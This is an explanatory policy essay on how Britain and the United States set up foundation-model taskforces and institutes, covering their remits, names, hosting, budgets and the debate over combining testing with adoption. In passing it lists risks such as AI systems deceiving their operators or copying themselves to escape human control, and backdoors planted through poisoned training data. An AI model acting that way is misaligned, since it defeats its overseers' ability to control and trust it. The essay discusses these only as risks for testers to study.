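# Government taskforces on foundation models: how states organise expertise to test and use large language models

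## What a foundation-model taskforce is for

A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on a very large amount of data and can be applied to many different tasks. Since 2023 several governments have set up expert units to study these models, test the most capable ones for dangerous abilities, and help public services and businesses use them. Britain's Foundation Model Taskforce, which ministers announced in March 2023, was an early example. Its successors in Britain and its counterpart in the United States are called institutes or centres, but they are set up similarly, with a defined mission, specialist staff, and more freedom than an ordinary directorate.

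### What the models are

Earlier AI systems mostly did one job each, such as looking for tumours in scans. The AI Council, a committee of outside experts that advised the British government, contrasted them with foundation models in its briefing note *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023). It observed that older systems were highly accurate on tightly specified tasks in controlled settings, while a foundation model can serve as the base for much broader tools.

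The difference comes from the training. Developers feed the model huge quantities of text, images, video or audio that nobody has labelled with right answers. For text, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment, and a training program adjusts the model's parameters (billions of internal numbers) to improve its predictions. Through this one process, the model learns skills such as translating, summarising or programming without anyone specifying them in advance. The Alan Turing Institute (2023), Britain's national institute for data science and AI, explained to a parliamentary inquiry that the word "foundation" refers to how people adapt the model afterwards.

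A large language model, or LLM, is a foundation model that mainly reads and produces text, including computer code. ChatGPT made LLMs famous in November 2022. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability that exists at the time, so the models that qualify change. In 2022 the AI Council pointed to GPT-3, an OpenAI model, as a sign of how fast the field was advancing. GPT-3 cost between $5 million and $12 million to train, according to estimates the council later cited, and is no longer a frontier model. When a government asks a unit to watch "the frontier", the models the unit has to study change as developers release more capable ones.

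### One model, many ministries

*The UK Large Language Models opportunity*, a draft AI Council memo from December 2022, shows how LLMs were seen before any taskforce existed. The Council imagined them tutoring pupils, bringing together a patient's scattered records for doctors, and helping citizens find information across government websites. It also thought hostile states were probably already using them for disinformation, and warned that within two to five years models might be scanning software for weaknesses and writing the code to exploit them. Schools, hospitals, police and intelligence agencies all had a stake in the same product, which came from a few companies.

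Few technologies spread across as many fields as language models. A health ministry can largely deal with scanners by itself because they stay in hospitals. But a language model that states falsehoods with confidence will do so in both a classroom and a benefits office, and one that finds software bugs for a bank's security team can also find them for a thief. If every ministry investigates alone, each needs the same scarce staff and has to ask the same developer for the same access. Avoiding this duplication is most of the case for a shared unit. The case for having that unit do everything is weaker, because people who know schools have to find out whether a tutoring program helps a particular class.

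The American government also divided this work among several agencies in June 2026. President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) gave three departments a joint assignment on the secure deployment of frontier models: the Treasury, the Department of War (through the National Security Agency) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency). It also required the budget office to look for grant money for AI tools that detect software vulnerabilities, and the personnel office to widen a hiring route for cybersecurity specialists.

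### Three jobs

A state may want three things from its experts, and early announcements tended to run them together.

Testing means finding out what a model can do, and in particular what harm it could do. Nobody can work out a model's abilities from its parameters, so evaluators give it tasks and see how far it gets. For example, NIST, the US standards agency, says that in April 2026 its testing centre, then called CAISI, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The centre's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), studies how much AI systems help someone planning a cyberattack, and how well safeguards stop models from assisting with harmful requests.

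Adoption means getting models into use in public services and the wider economy. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for US federal agencies, runs a shared AI platform for them called USAi, and CAISI agreed to support the evaluation of AI at the point of purchase. Evaluators looking for dangerous abilities test whether a determined user could do serious harm with a model. Purchasers also need testing skill, but they use it to find out whether the model does ordinary tasks correctly in everyday use, and a model can do well on one count and badly on the other.

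Building national capability is the most expensive job and the least clearly defined. It is usually called sovereign capability, meaning a state's ability to build, run or check AI systems without depending on foreign suppliers. Supercomputers are the concrete example. *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, a UK government press release of November 2023, cited new money for two machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. They were part of a £300 million network that ministers expected to increase Britain's AI supercomputing capacity thirtyfold. In its later response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, the government planned for a private partner to build a 100-megawatt data centre, growing to 500 megawatts, with secure computing capacity for the public sector. Isambard-AI and Dawn both run on chips that American companies designed, so they make Britain only partly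 independent of foreign suppliers.

### Why ordinary departments struggled

Skilled people were the immediate shortage. The AI Council listed skills, computing power and data as requirements for anyone working at this scale. Its 2022 memo argued that LLMs need a critical mass of specialists in one place, whereas governments benefit from spreading specialists around for other kinds of AI. The Council was writing about developing models, but testing seems to have followed the same pattern. UK AISI now has more than 100 technical staff. A department with two data scientists could not do even a fiftieth of its work, because a team below a certain size cannot do such work at all. When the UK government launched the institute in 2023, it described the team it had spent four months building as the first in any G7 government able to evaluate the risks of frontier models. If that is right, no G7 government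 had such a team before the middle of 2023.

Private companies owned the models. In 2022 the Council named OpenAI, Meta, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia as heavy investors and warned ministers that they risked "handing the keys" to overseas companies. A testing unit has a more immediate problem than lost sovereignty, because officials cannot examine an unreleased model on a company's servers unless the company lets them. The American centre still relies on voluntary agreements with developers, according to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Open-weight models are the exception because anyone can download their parameters, but the government usually gets them on the same day as everyone else.

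Government departments can also struggle to keep pace with model releases. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and the next version, GLM-5.3, 59 days later, on 14 August. The White House's June order gave its three departments 60 days for their joint assignment on frontier models, a short deadline for government. Departments that plan by the annual budget and consult for months before publishing guidance will often describe a model that its developer has already replaced.

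### What the advisers asked for

When the AI Council wrote its briefing note in April 2023, ministers had announced a taskforce but nobody had yet built it, and the Council offered its work as a way to refine the scope. Five members, led by the Cambridge computer scientist Neil Lawrence, drew on consultations across research, industry and civil society. They wanted seven functions, each with a verb for a title:

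- Scrutinise: test rigorously what foundation models can and cannot do.
- Steward: build responsible practice and standards into their development.
- Grow: strengthen British companies, partly through what the state buys.
- Promote: encourage use in areas of social need, with the public sector as an early customer.
- Innovate: provide infrastructure for open research.
- Collaborate: work with other countries.
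- Secure: make sure Britain has the AI capabilities that national security depends on, and can respond to new threats.

Scrutinising and stewarding are mostly testing work, growing and promoting concern adoption, and innovating and securing concern national capability. Collaboration is part of all three. The Council did not say which function should give way if money or staff ran short, though a taskforce with a fixed budget could hardly avoid choosing. One of the five, Marc Warner, also had an interest in the advice, as he was chief executive of Faculty, a British AI company of the kind that stood to gain from smarter public procurement.

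In December the Council had urged ministers to invest in creating a national and sovereign LLM. By April the emphasis had shifted, and the only detailed proposal was for a "proving ground" that would test models other people had built. The proposal was based on the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), which the United States founded in 1915 for fear of falling behind Europe in aviation, and which eventually became part of NASA. NACA did not build aircraft, but by the Second World War it was testing each new one before deployment, in wind tunnels and in flight, at Langley Field in Virginia. Its test pilots worked beside its engineers, so a fault that appeared in service became a research problem.

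This is an attractive picture of what a testing body could become, and British policy did move towards it, but the analogy makes the government's position look stronger than it is. The American state was buying the warplanes, so its testers could easily get them, whereas an AI company can sell a model to the world whether or not any ministry wants one. Standards also took a long time to develop. The NACA report on satisfactory flying qualities that the Council cites dates from 1941, 26 years after the committee began.

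The UK government at first gave a single unit nearly all of these purposes. *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, a press release of 24 April 2023, promised sovereign capability, broad adoption and global leadership on AI safety from a taskforce modelled on the pandemic's Vaccine Taskforce. The money was for infrastructure and public-service procurement, and the first pilots were due within six months. By November, when the unit became a permanent institute, ministers had decided to separate testing and safety research from adoption, and they described the unit's work as the former.

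### The changes of name

The British line runs as follows.

- March 2023: ministers announce a taskforce on foundation models in an update to their foreign and security policy.
- 24 April 2023: the Foundation Model Taskforce receives its initial £100 million.
- By 12 September 2023: the unit is the Frontier AI Taskforce. Ian Hogarth appears as its chair in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), the transcript of a House of Lords hearing.
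- 2 November 2023: the taskforce becomes the AI Safety Institute.
- 14 February 2025: the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renames it the AI Security Institute, a date that Kyle (2025) confirmed in a letter to the chair of a Commons committee.

The American line is shorter.

- November 2023: the US AI Safety Institute appears as a partner in the British launch.
- June 2025: in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, the department turns it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI.
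- Autumn 2026: CAISI becomes the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

Only some of these name changes altered the work. In 2023 ministers expected the British institute to examine risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. Kyle justified the 2025 name by pointing to weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office. Yet the institute still studies loss of control and AI's influence on people's views, so its research is broader than "security" suggests. The American centre moved towards adoption. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) put the spread of AI through the US economy first among CAISI's areas of focus. The latest American change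 looks cosmetic, because NIST gives CAISSI the same list of tasks that the Department of Commerce gave CAISI in 2025, apart from small edits and the use of "SI" in place of "AI".

The Trump White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), dated 29 September, announced an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. Technology companies generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond any human's. The federal term instead covers whatever US law already defined as AI, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, so a spam filter could qualify. Existing rules, contracts and grants keep the old wording. Agencies also mix the two terms. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found a State Department page that opens with "Super Intelligence" and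 then reverts to "AI" four times.

### What a minister has to settle

Ministers who set up a foundation-model taskforce, whatever they call it, face much the same questions, and their answers to the early questions limit how they can answer the later ones.

1. Should it test models, promote their use, or do both?
2. Which part of government should house it, with what legal powers and how much money?
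3. How will it recruit people whom AI companies also want, and how will it keep them?
4. How will it get hold of models before their developers release them?
5. What should it test for, and how will it stop the tests from leaking?
6. When a test turns up something alarming, who decides whether the release goes ahead?
7. Where should officials themselves use language models, and who checks the output?
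8. What can the state usefully do to help businesses adopt them safely?
9. How will anyone outside the body be able to tell whether it was worth the money?

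## Deciding the remit: testing, adoption or both

Ministers turned Britain's Foundation Model Taskforce into a testing institute by changing its remit a little in each text they published. They never announced that they had changed their minds.

### April to November 2023

In April the UK government expected the taskforce's spending on infrastructure and procurement to create openings for British firms. It also gave the taskforce a say in how Britain used roughly £900 million of Budget money for computing power. In the announcement, ministers presented safety mostly as a means to adoption. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, called safety and reliability the greatest capability Britain could develop, because the public and businesses would then trust the technology enough to use it. Ministers did not mention testing models before release.

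The UK government's June announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, added safety research as "a key focus" for the coming months, ahead of an international summit that autumn. It also reported that AI companies had promised early or priority access to their models. It kept the earlier aim of building national capability but no longer mentioned procurement or the six-month pilots.

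Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave similar advice in *What should the UK's £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?* (Clark, 2023). He argued that the unit should concentrate on evaluating frontier models, looking for unknown abilities and exploring whether dangerous ones were possible. Although he wrote in a personal capacity, he had an obvious interest in how the taskforce would test Anthropic's models.

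By 7 September 2023, when the taskforce took the name Frontier AI Taskforce, Hogarth was describing its whole mission as building a research team "that can evaluate risk at the frontier of AI" (Frontier AI Taskforce, first progress report, 2023). Public services were now represented only by one seat on the advisory board, for a practising GP who could speak about how patients and doctors use chatbots.

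Twelve days later, ministers gave Parliament a different official remit for the taskforce, with three jobs instead of one. In UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), they said the taskforce's teams would develop safety research, strengthen British AI capability and deliver public-sector uses of frontier models.

Hogarth had already offered a way to reconcile them. On 12 September, Baroness Harding, a member of the Communications and Digital Committee, asked him whether the taskforce was there to reduce risks rather than to create opportunities for the country. He said no, calling it a "sequencing challenge" in which national security came first and the opportunities would follow once his team had got to grips with the dangers. He had learned from start-ups that "if you try to do everything at once, you tend to do nothing".

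The taskforce never got to the second part of the sequence. On 2 November its host ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), published *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which divided the taskforce's work. The new institute kept the safety research and evaluations, while finding new public-sector uses for AI and strengthening Britain's own capabilities would stay in the ministry "as policy functions". DSIT also set limits that no earlier text had contained. The institute would not be a regulator, declare any system safe or take responsibility for release decisions.

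In April, ministers promised the original £100 million for infrastructure and procurement. DSIT later cited the same sum as evidence that Britain was providing more funding for AI safety than any other country.

The six months for the pilots ended on 24 October. The official summary of the second progress report, by Hogarth (2023), came out six days later and covered recruitment, partner organisations, help with the Isambard-AI supercomputer and research for the summit, but did not mention any pilots. In late November Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, told the Communications and Digital Committee that departments were each identifying their own approaches, and that he did not expect AI models serving several departments until the following year. Some department may well have been running its own trial, but neither account mentions one run by the taskforce.

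### Reasons to keep the jobs together

The shortage of experts is a reason both to have a shared unit and to give it both testing and adoption. When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, DSIT employed about 1,500 civil servants, one of whom was a frontier AI researcher. Separate units for the two jobs would have competed for the same few recruits. The skills also overlap. Someone who can adapt a model to test how much it would help a hacker can probably also explain to a benefits office why its chatbot invents rules. Hogarth told the Lords that his technical recruits would build the tools to assess risks and also help apply AI to public services.

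Testers could also learn from real use, which exposes failures that laboratory tests are not designed to find. Neil Lawrence, the Cambridge professor who had led the AI Council's briefing note, described to the same Communications and Digital Committee two ways an organisation can absorb a new technology. It can put specialists beside the people who own a problem, as Amazon did when Lawrence worked on its supply chain. Or it can gather them in a central group, which builds deep expertise quickly but then struggles to spread it. Lawrence had chaired a group that fed ideas to the taskforce, and some of the ideas he liked involved working closely with government call centres.

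DSIT wanted some of this knowledge for the institute. It expected the institute to do part of its work on social harms after models were in use, drawing on usage data and incident reports. An adoption team would already have had some of that material, while a separate testing body has to ask for it.

Ministers relied most on the last argument, which is about trust. Camrose told the Lords that safety was "a necessary precondition to innovation", since people will not adopt what they do not trust. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to the committee's chair, Donelan (2023) similarly wrote that the institute would "pave the way" for wider use by making advanced AI safer.

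This justifies having testers, but it is a weak reason to put them in the same unit as the staff who promote adoption. It also holds only if the tests cover what adopters worry about. A finding that a model refuses to help with nerve agents, for example, will not reassure a hospital manager about the model's patient summaries.

### Reasons to separate them

Under the April plan, one unit would have bought AI for public services and also vouched for the reliability of the models. Its officials would have had to report faults in systems they had chosen themselves, perhaps in a pilot that their minister had already announced. The Frontier AI Taskforce argued that "a neutral third party" must develop the tests, or else AI companies would be "marking their own homework". The same objection applies to a government that tests a model it has just bought.

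Another problem for a joint body is that one job can be more urgent than the other, as the British record shows fairly clearly. The summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 gave the safety work a fixed date and a global audience. The only comparable date for service work, such as improving a call centre, was the pilots deadline, which passed quietly. Hogarth had a serious reason for putting safety first. He reminded the Lords of WannaCry, the ransomware attack that by his account cost £90 million and halted processes at more than 80 NHS trusts. If models were about to make such attacks easier, it was reasonable to delay service reform by a few months.

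A team that must test models for dangers before it works on adoption may never get to adoption, because developers keep releasing more capable models and each one needs testing. Ministers who want both done at once need someone whose only job is adoption, the slower of the two.

Companies might also tell a customer less than they would tell a tester. In June 2023 they promised access "for research and safety purposes". A cautious company would worry that a government department that had seen a model's weak points before launch could use them to bargain over price, or accidentally reveal information to a rival bidder.

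This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it, and one British episode counts against it. When the UK government renamed the institute in February 2025, it announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services in the same press release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he looked forward to exploring how its assistant Claude could help government agencies, and that the company would keep working with the institute on evaluations. Evidently a company can accept the state as both evaluator and prospective customer, at least when it deals with different teams. A separate unit for sovereign AI had handled the agreement, but both teams answered to the same technology secretary, who would have been in an awkward position if the institute had found something alarming in Claude at the time.

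### The Atomic Energy Commission

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the US Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission to encourage a civilian nuclear industry and also to protect the public from its reactors. The Commission held both duties for two decades. The commissioners saw the difficulty of combining them, and in 1961 they moved the regulatory staff out from under the general manager, who ran the development programmes, but they remained responsible for both.

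At the US Atomic Energy Commission, the development side kept the money for safety research. The commission's reactor chief, Milton Shaw, gave the breeder, a new type of reactor that makes more fuel than it uses, priority over safety questions about the ordinary reactors that utilities were already ordering. In 1972 and 1973 the commission held long public hearings on whether emergency cooling would work if a reactor lost its normal coolant, and some experts from its own laboratories testified that they doubted the official position. Congress abolished the commission in 1974. From January 1975 the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed reactors and had its own research office, while a separate agency took over development.

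The split reduced the conflict of interest but did not end it. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission under the mathematician John Kemeny found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the regulator. Many of its staff had come from the old commission, and not all of them had changed how they thought.

The comparison with AI has limits. The Atomic Energy Commission licensed reactors, so a bad judgement could put an unsafe one into service, whereas the British institute licenses nothing. The lesson about research money applies better. A body that promotes a technology and controls the safety budget can leave an experiment unfunded and so avoid an unwelcome finding without having to suppress it.

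On balance the evidence favours separate bodies, each with its own head and budget, that lend each other experts. Britain provides the best evidence for the fear that urgent work would crowd out slow work, and the nuclear case supports the concern about promoters judging their own product. Neither case provides much evidence on whether companies withhold information from customers.

Britain has since adopted something close to this arrangement, with both bodies in the central office that serves the prime minister and the Cabinet. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* announced a new AI Taskforce in July 2026 to lead adoption across the public sector. Ministers again took the Vaccine Taskforce as a model, as they had in April 2023. They also moved responsibility for UK AISI into the same office as the new taskforce. Ollie Ilott, who was director of the 2023 taskforce,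 leads the new one, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) records that in September Leung, until then the institute's chief technology officer, became its vice-chair and also security adviser to the taskforce.

Sharing an adviser eases some of the scarcity without merging the two staffs, but the testers may drift into helping with deployment because the people who want help now work so close by. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, warn the institute against overstretching its technical staff, and give leading public-sector deployment as an example of what it should leave to others. They would let it support government buyers more narrowly, by helping to set the requirements for firms that check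 AI systems in critical infrastructure. They say even their wider plan for the institute to support British checking firms would need "a conscious political decision to widen its mandate". When the 2023 taskforce lost two of its three jobs, nobody had to defend such a decision in public.

### How wide a range of risks

A government that settles on testing still has to decide what to test for. In 2023 British ministers wanted nearly everything, and DSIT sorted the institute's early work into four areas:

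- abilities that would help someone do deliberate harm, for instance with a cyberattack or a biological weapon;
- effects on society, including privacy, manipulation, discrimination and trust in institutions;
- weaknesses in the safeguards and security of AI systems;
- abilities that could let a system escape human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself.

As well as general-purpose models, the remit DSIT set for the institute could include a system built for one specific task if it had high potential for harm.

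These areas call for different kinds of work. A few biologists can find out in a week whether an unreleased model gives usable help with a dangerous pathogen. Bias in a recruitment tool may show only after an employer has set the tool up in a particular way and used it in thousands of decisions about real applicants. To study such bias, the institute would have needed social scientists, data from employers and public bodies, and time, while its other work focused on testing models before launch. The taskforce had made a start by bringing in the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to help design social evaluations.

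In February 2025 Peter Kyle narrowed the institute's remit. The UK government announced that the renamed institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would instead study the most serious risks. In the same press release, Kyle said that its work "won't change", and Hogarth, still its chair, said that it had focused on security from the start. The announcement dropped biased outputs and systemic discrimination, which DSIT had named among the institute's first evaluation priorities, though Kyle and Hogarth may have been right about how the staff spent most of their time.

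Four months later, the U.S. Department of Commerce changed the American centre's scope, telling it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The department also added hidden weaknesses and foreign influence in AI systems from rival countries, a concern absent from the British texts.

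| Risk | Britain, November 2023 | Britain since February 2025 | CAISI, now CAISSI, since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Cybercrime only | Yes, with a dedicated crime team | Not named |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | Not a focus | Not named |
| Persuasion and disinformation | Yes | Persuasion research continues | Only as foreign influence |
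| Loss of human control | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| Backdoors in rivals' models | Not named | Not named | Yes |

The word "demonstrable" is useful because it requires testers to show that a danger exists before anyone acts on it, and discourages them from spending public money on speculation. But a body that waits for risks to be demonstrable will be late to identify new ones. DSIT gave the British institute the opposite instruction in 2023, when it made the mission "to minimise surprise", which means looking for abilities that nobody has yet shown. The clearest example of the difference is loss of control, which the American list leaves out.

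The limits of a narrow remit can also be unclear. The AI Security Institute kept its persuasion research, including large experiments it published in the journal *Science*. This work can count as security research because a hostile state could use the same techniques as an advertiser, even though it sounds like work on a social harm. Research on bias has not been counted as security research.

### Critics from two directions

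The first complaint was that Britain had become too focused on catastrophic risks. In February 2024 the Lords committee that had questioned Hogarth published its report on large language models. The committee supported the government's approach overall, but Lewis Silkin's *UK regulation of AI and large language models* (2024) quotes its finding that ministers had "recently pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high‑stakes AI safety". The peers wanted ministers to do more to promote the opportunities of AI and to pay more attention to near-term risks. SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024) summarises their warning that Britain would otherwise lose international influence and come to depend on overseas technology firms.

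Ministers had already partly conceded the point. When the committee's chair asked whether the emphasis had moved to safety since the spring, Camrose said, "I do acknowledge that." He attributed the shift to the effort put into the institute and the summit, and called the choice between safety and innovation something of a false dichotomy. Donelan later conceded less, writing to the chair in May 2024 that she hoped to assure the peers that the government's approach was balanced (Donelan, 2024).

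A government can give its institute a narrow remit and still have a balanced approach to AI overall, provided that other units cover the rest. DSIT had in mind a central function that monitored all AI risks and advised regulators. Lizzie Greenhalgh, the official responsible for AI regulation, described it to the Communications and Digital Committee and praised its team, but when Harding asked for its budget, she did not know the figure. The peers could see how much money the institute was getting, so they had reason to wonder how much of the remaining work the central function could do.

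The Bishop of Leeds, another member, asked whether the institute employed ethicists. Camrose could not say, but a colleague answered that the institute would need some because it planned to study manipulation and trust. The 2025 change weakened that answer, which depended on the broad 2023 scope.

The second group of critics objected to that change. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes one who called fast action on criminal misuse "laudable" but was "deeply concerned" that ministers had cut bias from the scope. The same critic said people still needed to understand how AI affects inequality, jobs and the environment, and that the government had earlier committed the institute to dealing with a range of such harms.

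The AI Now Institute, a research group, raised a different concern in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*. It saw the UK institute's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a turn towards using frontier AI in defence, and argued that such systems could endanger national security because they are vulnerable to cyberattack. A testing body that grows close to the military faces the promoter's problem again, because the defence ministry is eager to use the systems being tested.

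Kyle replied, in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), that none of the growth the government hoped for from AI was possible unless it could reduce the risks. This explains why ministers care about security, but not why they dropped bias. Baroness Lloyd came closer to explaining that in a parliamentary reply that October, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). She said the institute studies the most serious emerging risks, while existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use, under laws that already cover data protection, competition and equality.

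That is a reasonable division of labour. Equality law is more useful than a research paper to someone whom a biased system has turned down for a job, and ministers have continued to make rules on social harms outside the institute. In an October 2026 speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026), a minister who also leads the adoption taskforce, took credit for banning the use of AI to create intimate images of women and girls without their consent. But regulators need evidence about how models behave, and the 2023 plan was for the institute to supply some of it. If ministers remove bias from the institute's remit, they should be able to say which regulator now has staff who can test for it.

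### A remit checklist, applied to CAISSI

The American centre is a useful case to try these lessons on, because NIST publishes its remit as a list of six tasks. In short, CAISSI is to:

1. write guidelines on measuring and improving security, and help industry develop voluntary standards;
2. make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified tests for national security risks;
3. assess American and adversary systems, the spread of foreign ones and the state of international competition;
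4. look for security weaknesses and foreign influence in adversaries' systems;
5. coordinate with other agencies, including those for defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence;
6. represent American interests abroad, against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" and for US "dominance" of international standards.

A minister could put five questions to a list like this before signing it.

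**Does the body have a stake in the products' success?** CAISI tests American models and is also industry's main point of contact in government. When the centre was reorganised in 2025, Lutnick said it would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation. If its staff found that a Chinese model resisted misuse better than an American rival, the testers should report it plainly, but colleagues whose job is to help American industry would much prefer that they didn't.

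Only the fourth task requires staff to look for backdoors, and it covers only adversaries' systems. An American model could also contain a backdoor, planted by an employee or introduced through poisoned training data. The second task might catch it. Using the same tests for American and foreign models, and publishing the method, would make the comparisons in the third task more credible abroad.

**Can the body negotiate over rules that its own findings bear on?** Standards diplomacy and testing could conflict here. CAISSI's evaluators might find that a certain safeguard fails unless developers check it every month. If a foreign government then proposed to make monthly checks compulsory, the sixth task would have CAISSI arguing against the rule while holding some of the best evidence for it. Foreign officials would soon ask whether the centre's technical opinions were also bargaining positions.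 A trade ministry could negotiate instead and ask the testers to give evidence.

The dangers named in CAISI's remit are cyber, biological and chemical. The words "such as" allow CAISI to examine other risks but do not require it to, and the list does not assign loss of control or discrimination to any other agency.

NIST does not rank CAISI's six tasks, so it is unclear which would be dropped when staff are short. CAISI is a very small body, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Without published research, outsiders cannot easily tell how its experts divide their time between testing, helping industry and preparing for standards meetings.

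## Choosing the host, the powers and the budget

British ministers based the Foundation Model Taskforce, launched in 2023, on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought COVID-19 vaccines early and in quantity. Few parts of Britain's pandemic response had a better reputation. Like its predecessor, the new taskforce was given a chair from outside the civil service, a direct line to the prime minister, and "the same agility and delegated authority".

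### How the Vaccine Taskforce worked

The government created the Vaccine Taskforce in April 2020 because it doubted that the civil service knew enough to secure vaccines quickly, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020). The venture capitalist Kate Bingham started as chair in May. She set the strategy and reported to the prime minister, not to the business department that housed the taskforce. A separate senior official answered for the taskforce's performance to the department's top civil servant, who, as accounting officer, has to justify the department's spending to Parliament in person. By December the taskforce had the equivalent of about 202 full-time staff, some 80 of them from outside the civil service.

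Delegated authority means permission to spend up to a set limit without asking the centre of government. The Treasury raised the business department's limit from £70 million to £150 million for each investment, and the Cabinet Office raised its limit on commercial purchases from £10 million to £50 million. Anything above £150 million still went to the department's investment committee, but the committee now took seven to nine days to review the taskforce's proposals instead of four weeks. A new panel of four ministers reviewed the large proposals too. It had met six times by 8 December 2020 and approved every vaccine contract. Each proposal still needed a full business case, so much of the time saved must have come from senior people agreeing to read the papers immediately.

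The taskforce also spread its risk across several vaccines. Officials found around 190 in development worldwide, cut the list to 23, started detailed checks on 12, and by 8 December had signed contracts for five, covering 267 million doses. In June they had estimated the chance of developing a vaccine and deploying it on schedule at between 26% and 77%. They committed £914 million in upfront payments before the regulator had approved any vaccine, and only one of the five contracts provided for a full refund of the upfront payment if the vaccine failed.

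Vaccination may have averted as many as 128,000 deaths by the end of September 2021, according to an official estimate in the National Audit Office's *The rollout of the COVID-19 vaccination programme in England* (2022). According to Civil Service World's *NAO lauds vaccine rollout but flags staff-fatigue concerns*, the auditors thought that securing supply early had been crucial, and credited the Vaccine Taskforce and its partners with a clear strategy.

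The 2020 audit, which did not assess value for money, also found some disorganisation. The senior official's exact responsibilities remained unsettled until November, seven months after the start. The checks on rival vaccines used no common scoring system, so the reasons for choosing each one were hard to compare. Public Health England complained that people who knew how to run a vaccination programme were often missing from the taskforce's senior boards. They did not get regular seats until September.

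### Where the comparison breaks down

The Vaccine Taskforce had a definite product and a point at which it could stop. A regulator decided whether each vaccine was safe and effective, the taskforce could count the doses it had secured, and the Treasury approved money only for work up to the financial year 2022–23. Testing AI models has no comparable end point. An evaluation covers one version of a model, which its developer may replace within months, and no British regulator then decides whether the model can be sold. A testing body therefore needs money every year for as long as companies keep building new models.

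The two taskforces also had very different purchasing power. The National Audit Office put the Vaccine Taskforce's expected running costs at £91 million up to 2022–23. Its total funding up to March 2022 was £4.6 billion, mainly for buying vaccines, which gave drug companies a good reason to deal with its small team of experts. The Foundation Model Taskforce's initial budget of £100 million was less than officials could approve for a single vaccine investment without going to the panel of ministers. Testers most want early access to an AI company's model, and no company was selling that. Permission to spend quickly therefore helped the AI taskforce much less than it had helped the vaccine buyers.

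Appointing a chair from outside government carried over better, because Ian Hogarth, an investor, could talk to the founders of AI companies much as Bingham could talk to drug companies. Public Health England's complaint also applies to AI. A taskforce that has to promote AI in hospitals or benefits offices needs people who run them on its board from the first month.

### How free the start-up was

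Hogarth's first progress report described the Frontier AI Taskforce as "a start-up inside government", and a background note in the report added that it "plays by the same rules as the rest of government". The top official at DSIT, its host ministry, remained answerable for the money as accounting officer. Spending went through the ministry's ordinary accounts and Treasury controls. Recruits had to follow DSIT's policy on conflicts of interest and, when they left, the standard restrictions on outside jobs. Hogarth reported jointly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, whereas Bingham had reported to the prime minister alone.

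Ministers had promised the Vaccine Taskforce's delegated authority in June. The background note, three months later, did not mention a raised spending limit.

The taskforce did have the prime minister's attention. Downing Street released Ollie Ilott, who had been running the prime minister's domestic private office, to be its director, and the data science team at No. 10 helped to provide computing power. A prime minister can give this kind of help quickly and without changing any rules, but a successor can stop it just as quickly.

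The ordinary rules probably helped the taskforce more than they hindered it. Hogarth agreed to sell his personal holdings in firms that built foundation models or tools for making them safe. A testing body whose chair owned shares in the companies it tested would have had little credibility, however quickly it worked.

The institute has kept its direct access to the prime minister through three changes of name, though that access has depended on individuals. Until Jade Leung changed roles in September 2026, she was also the prime minister's adviser on AI, and the Cabinet Office said only that a new adviser would follow "in due course". The institute's directors then wrote to the prime minister directly, bypassing the ministers in between, and the institute published the letter on its website on 30 November (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security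 Institute*).

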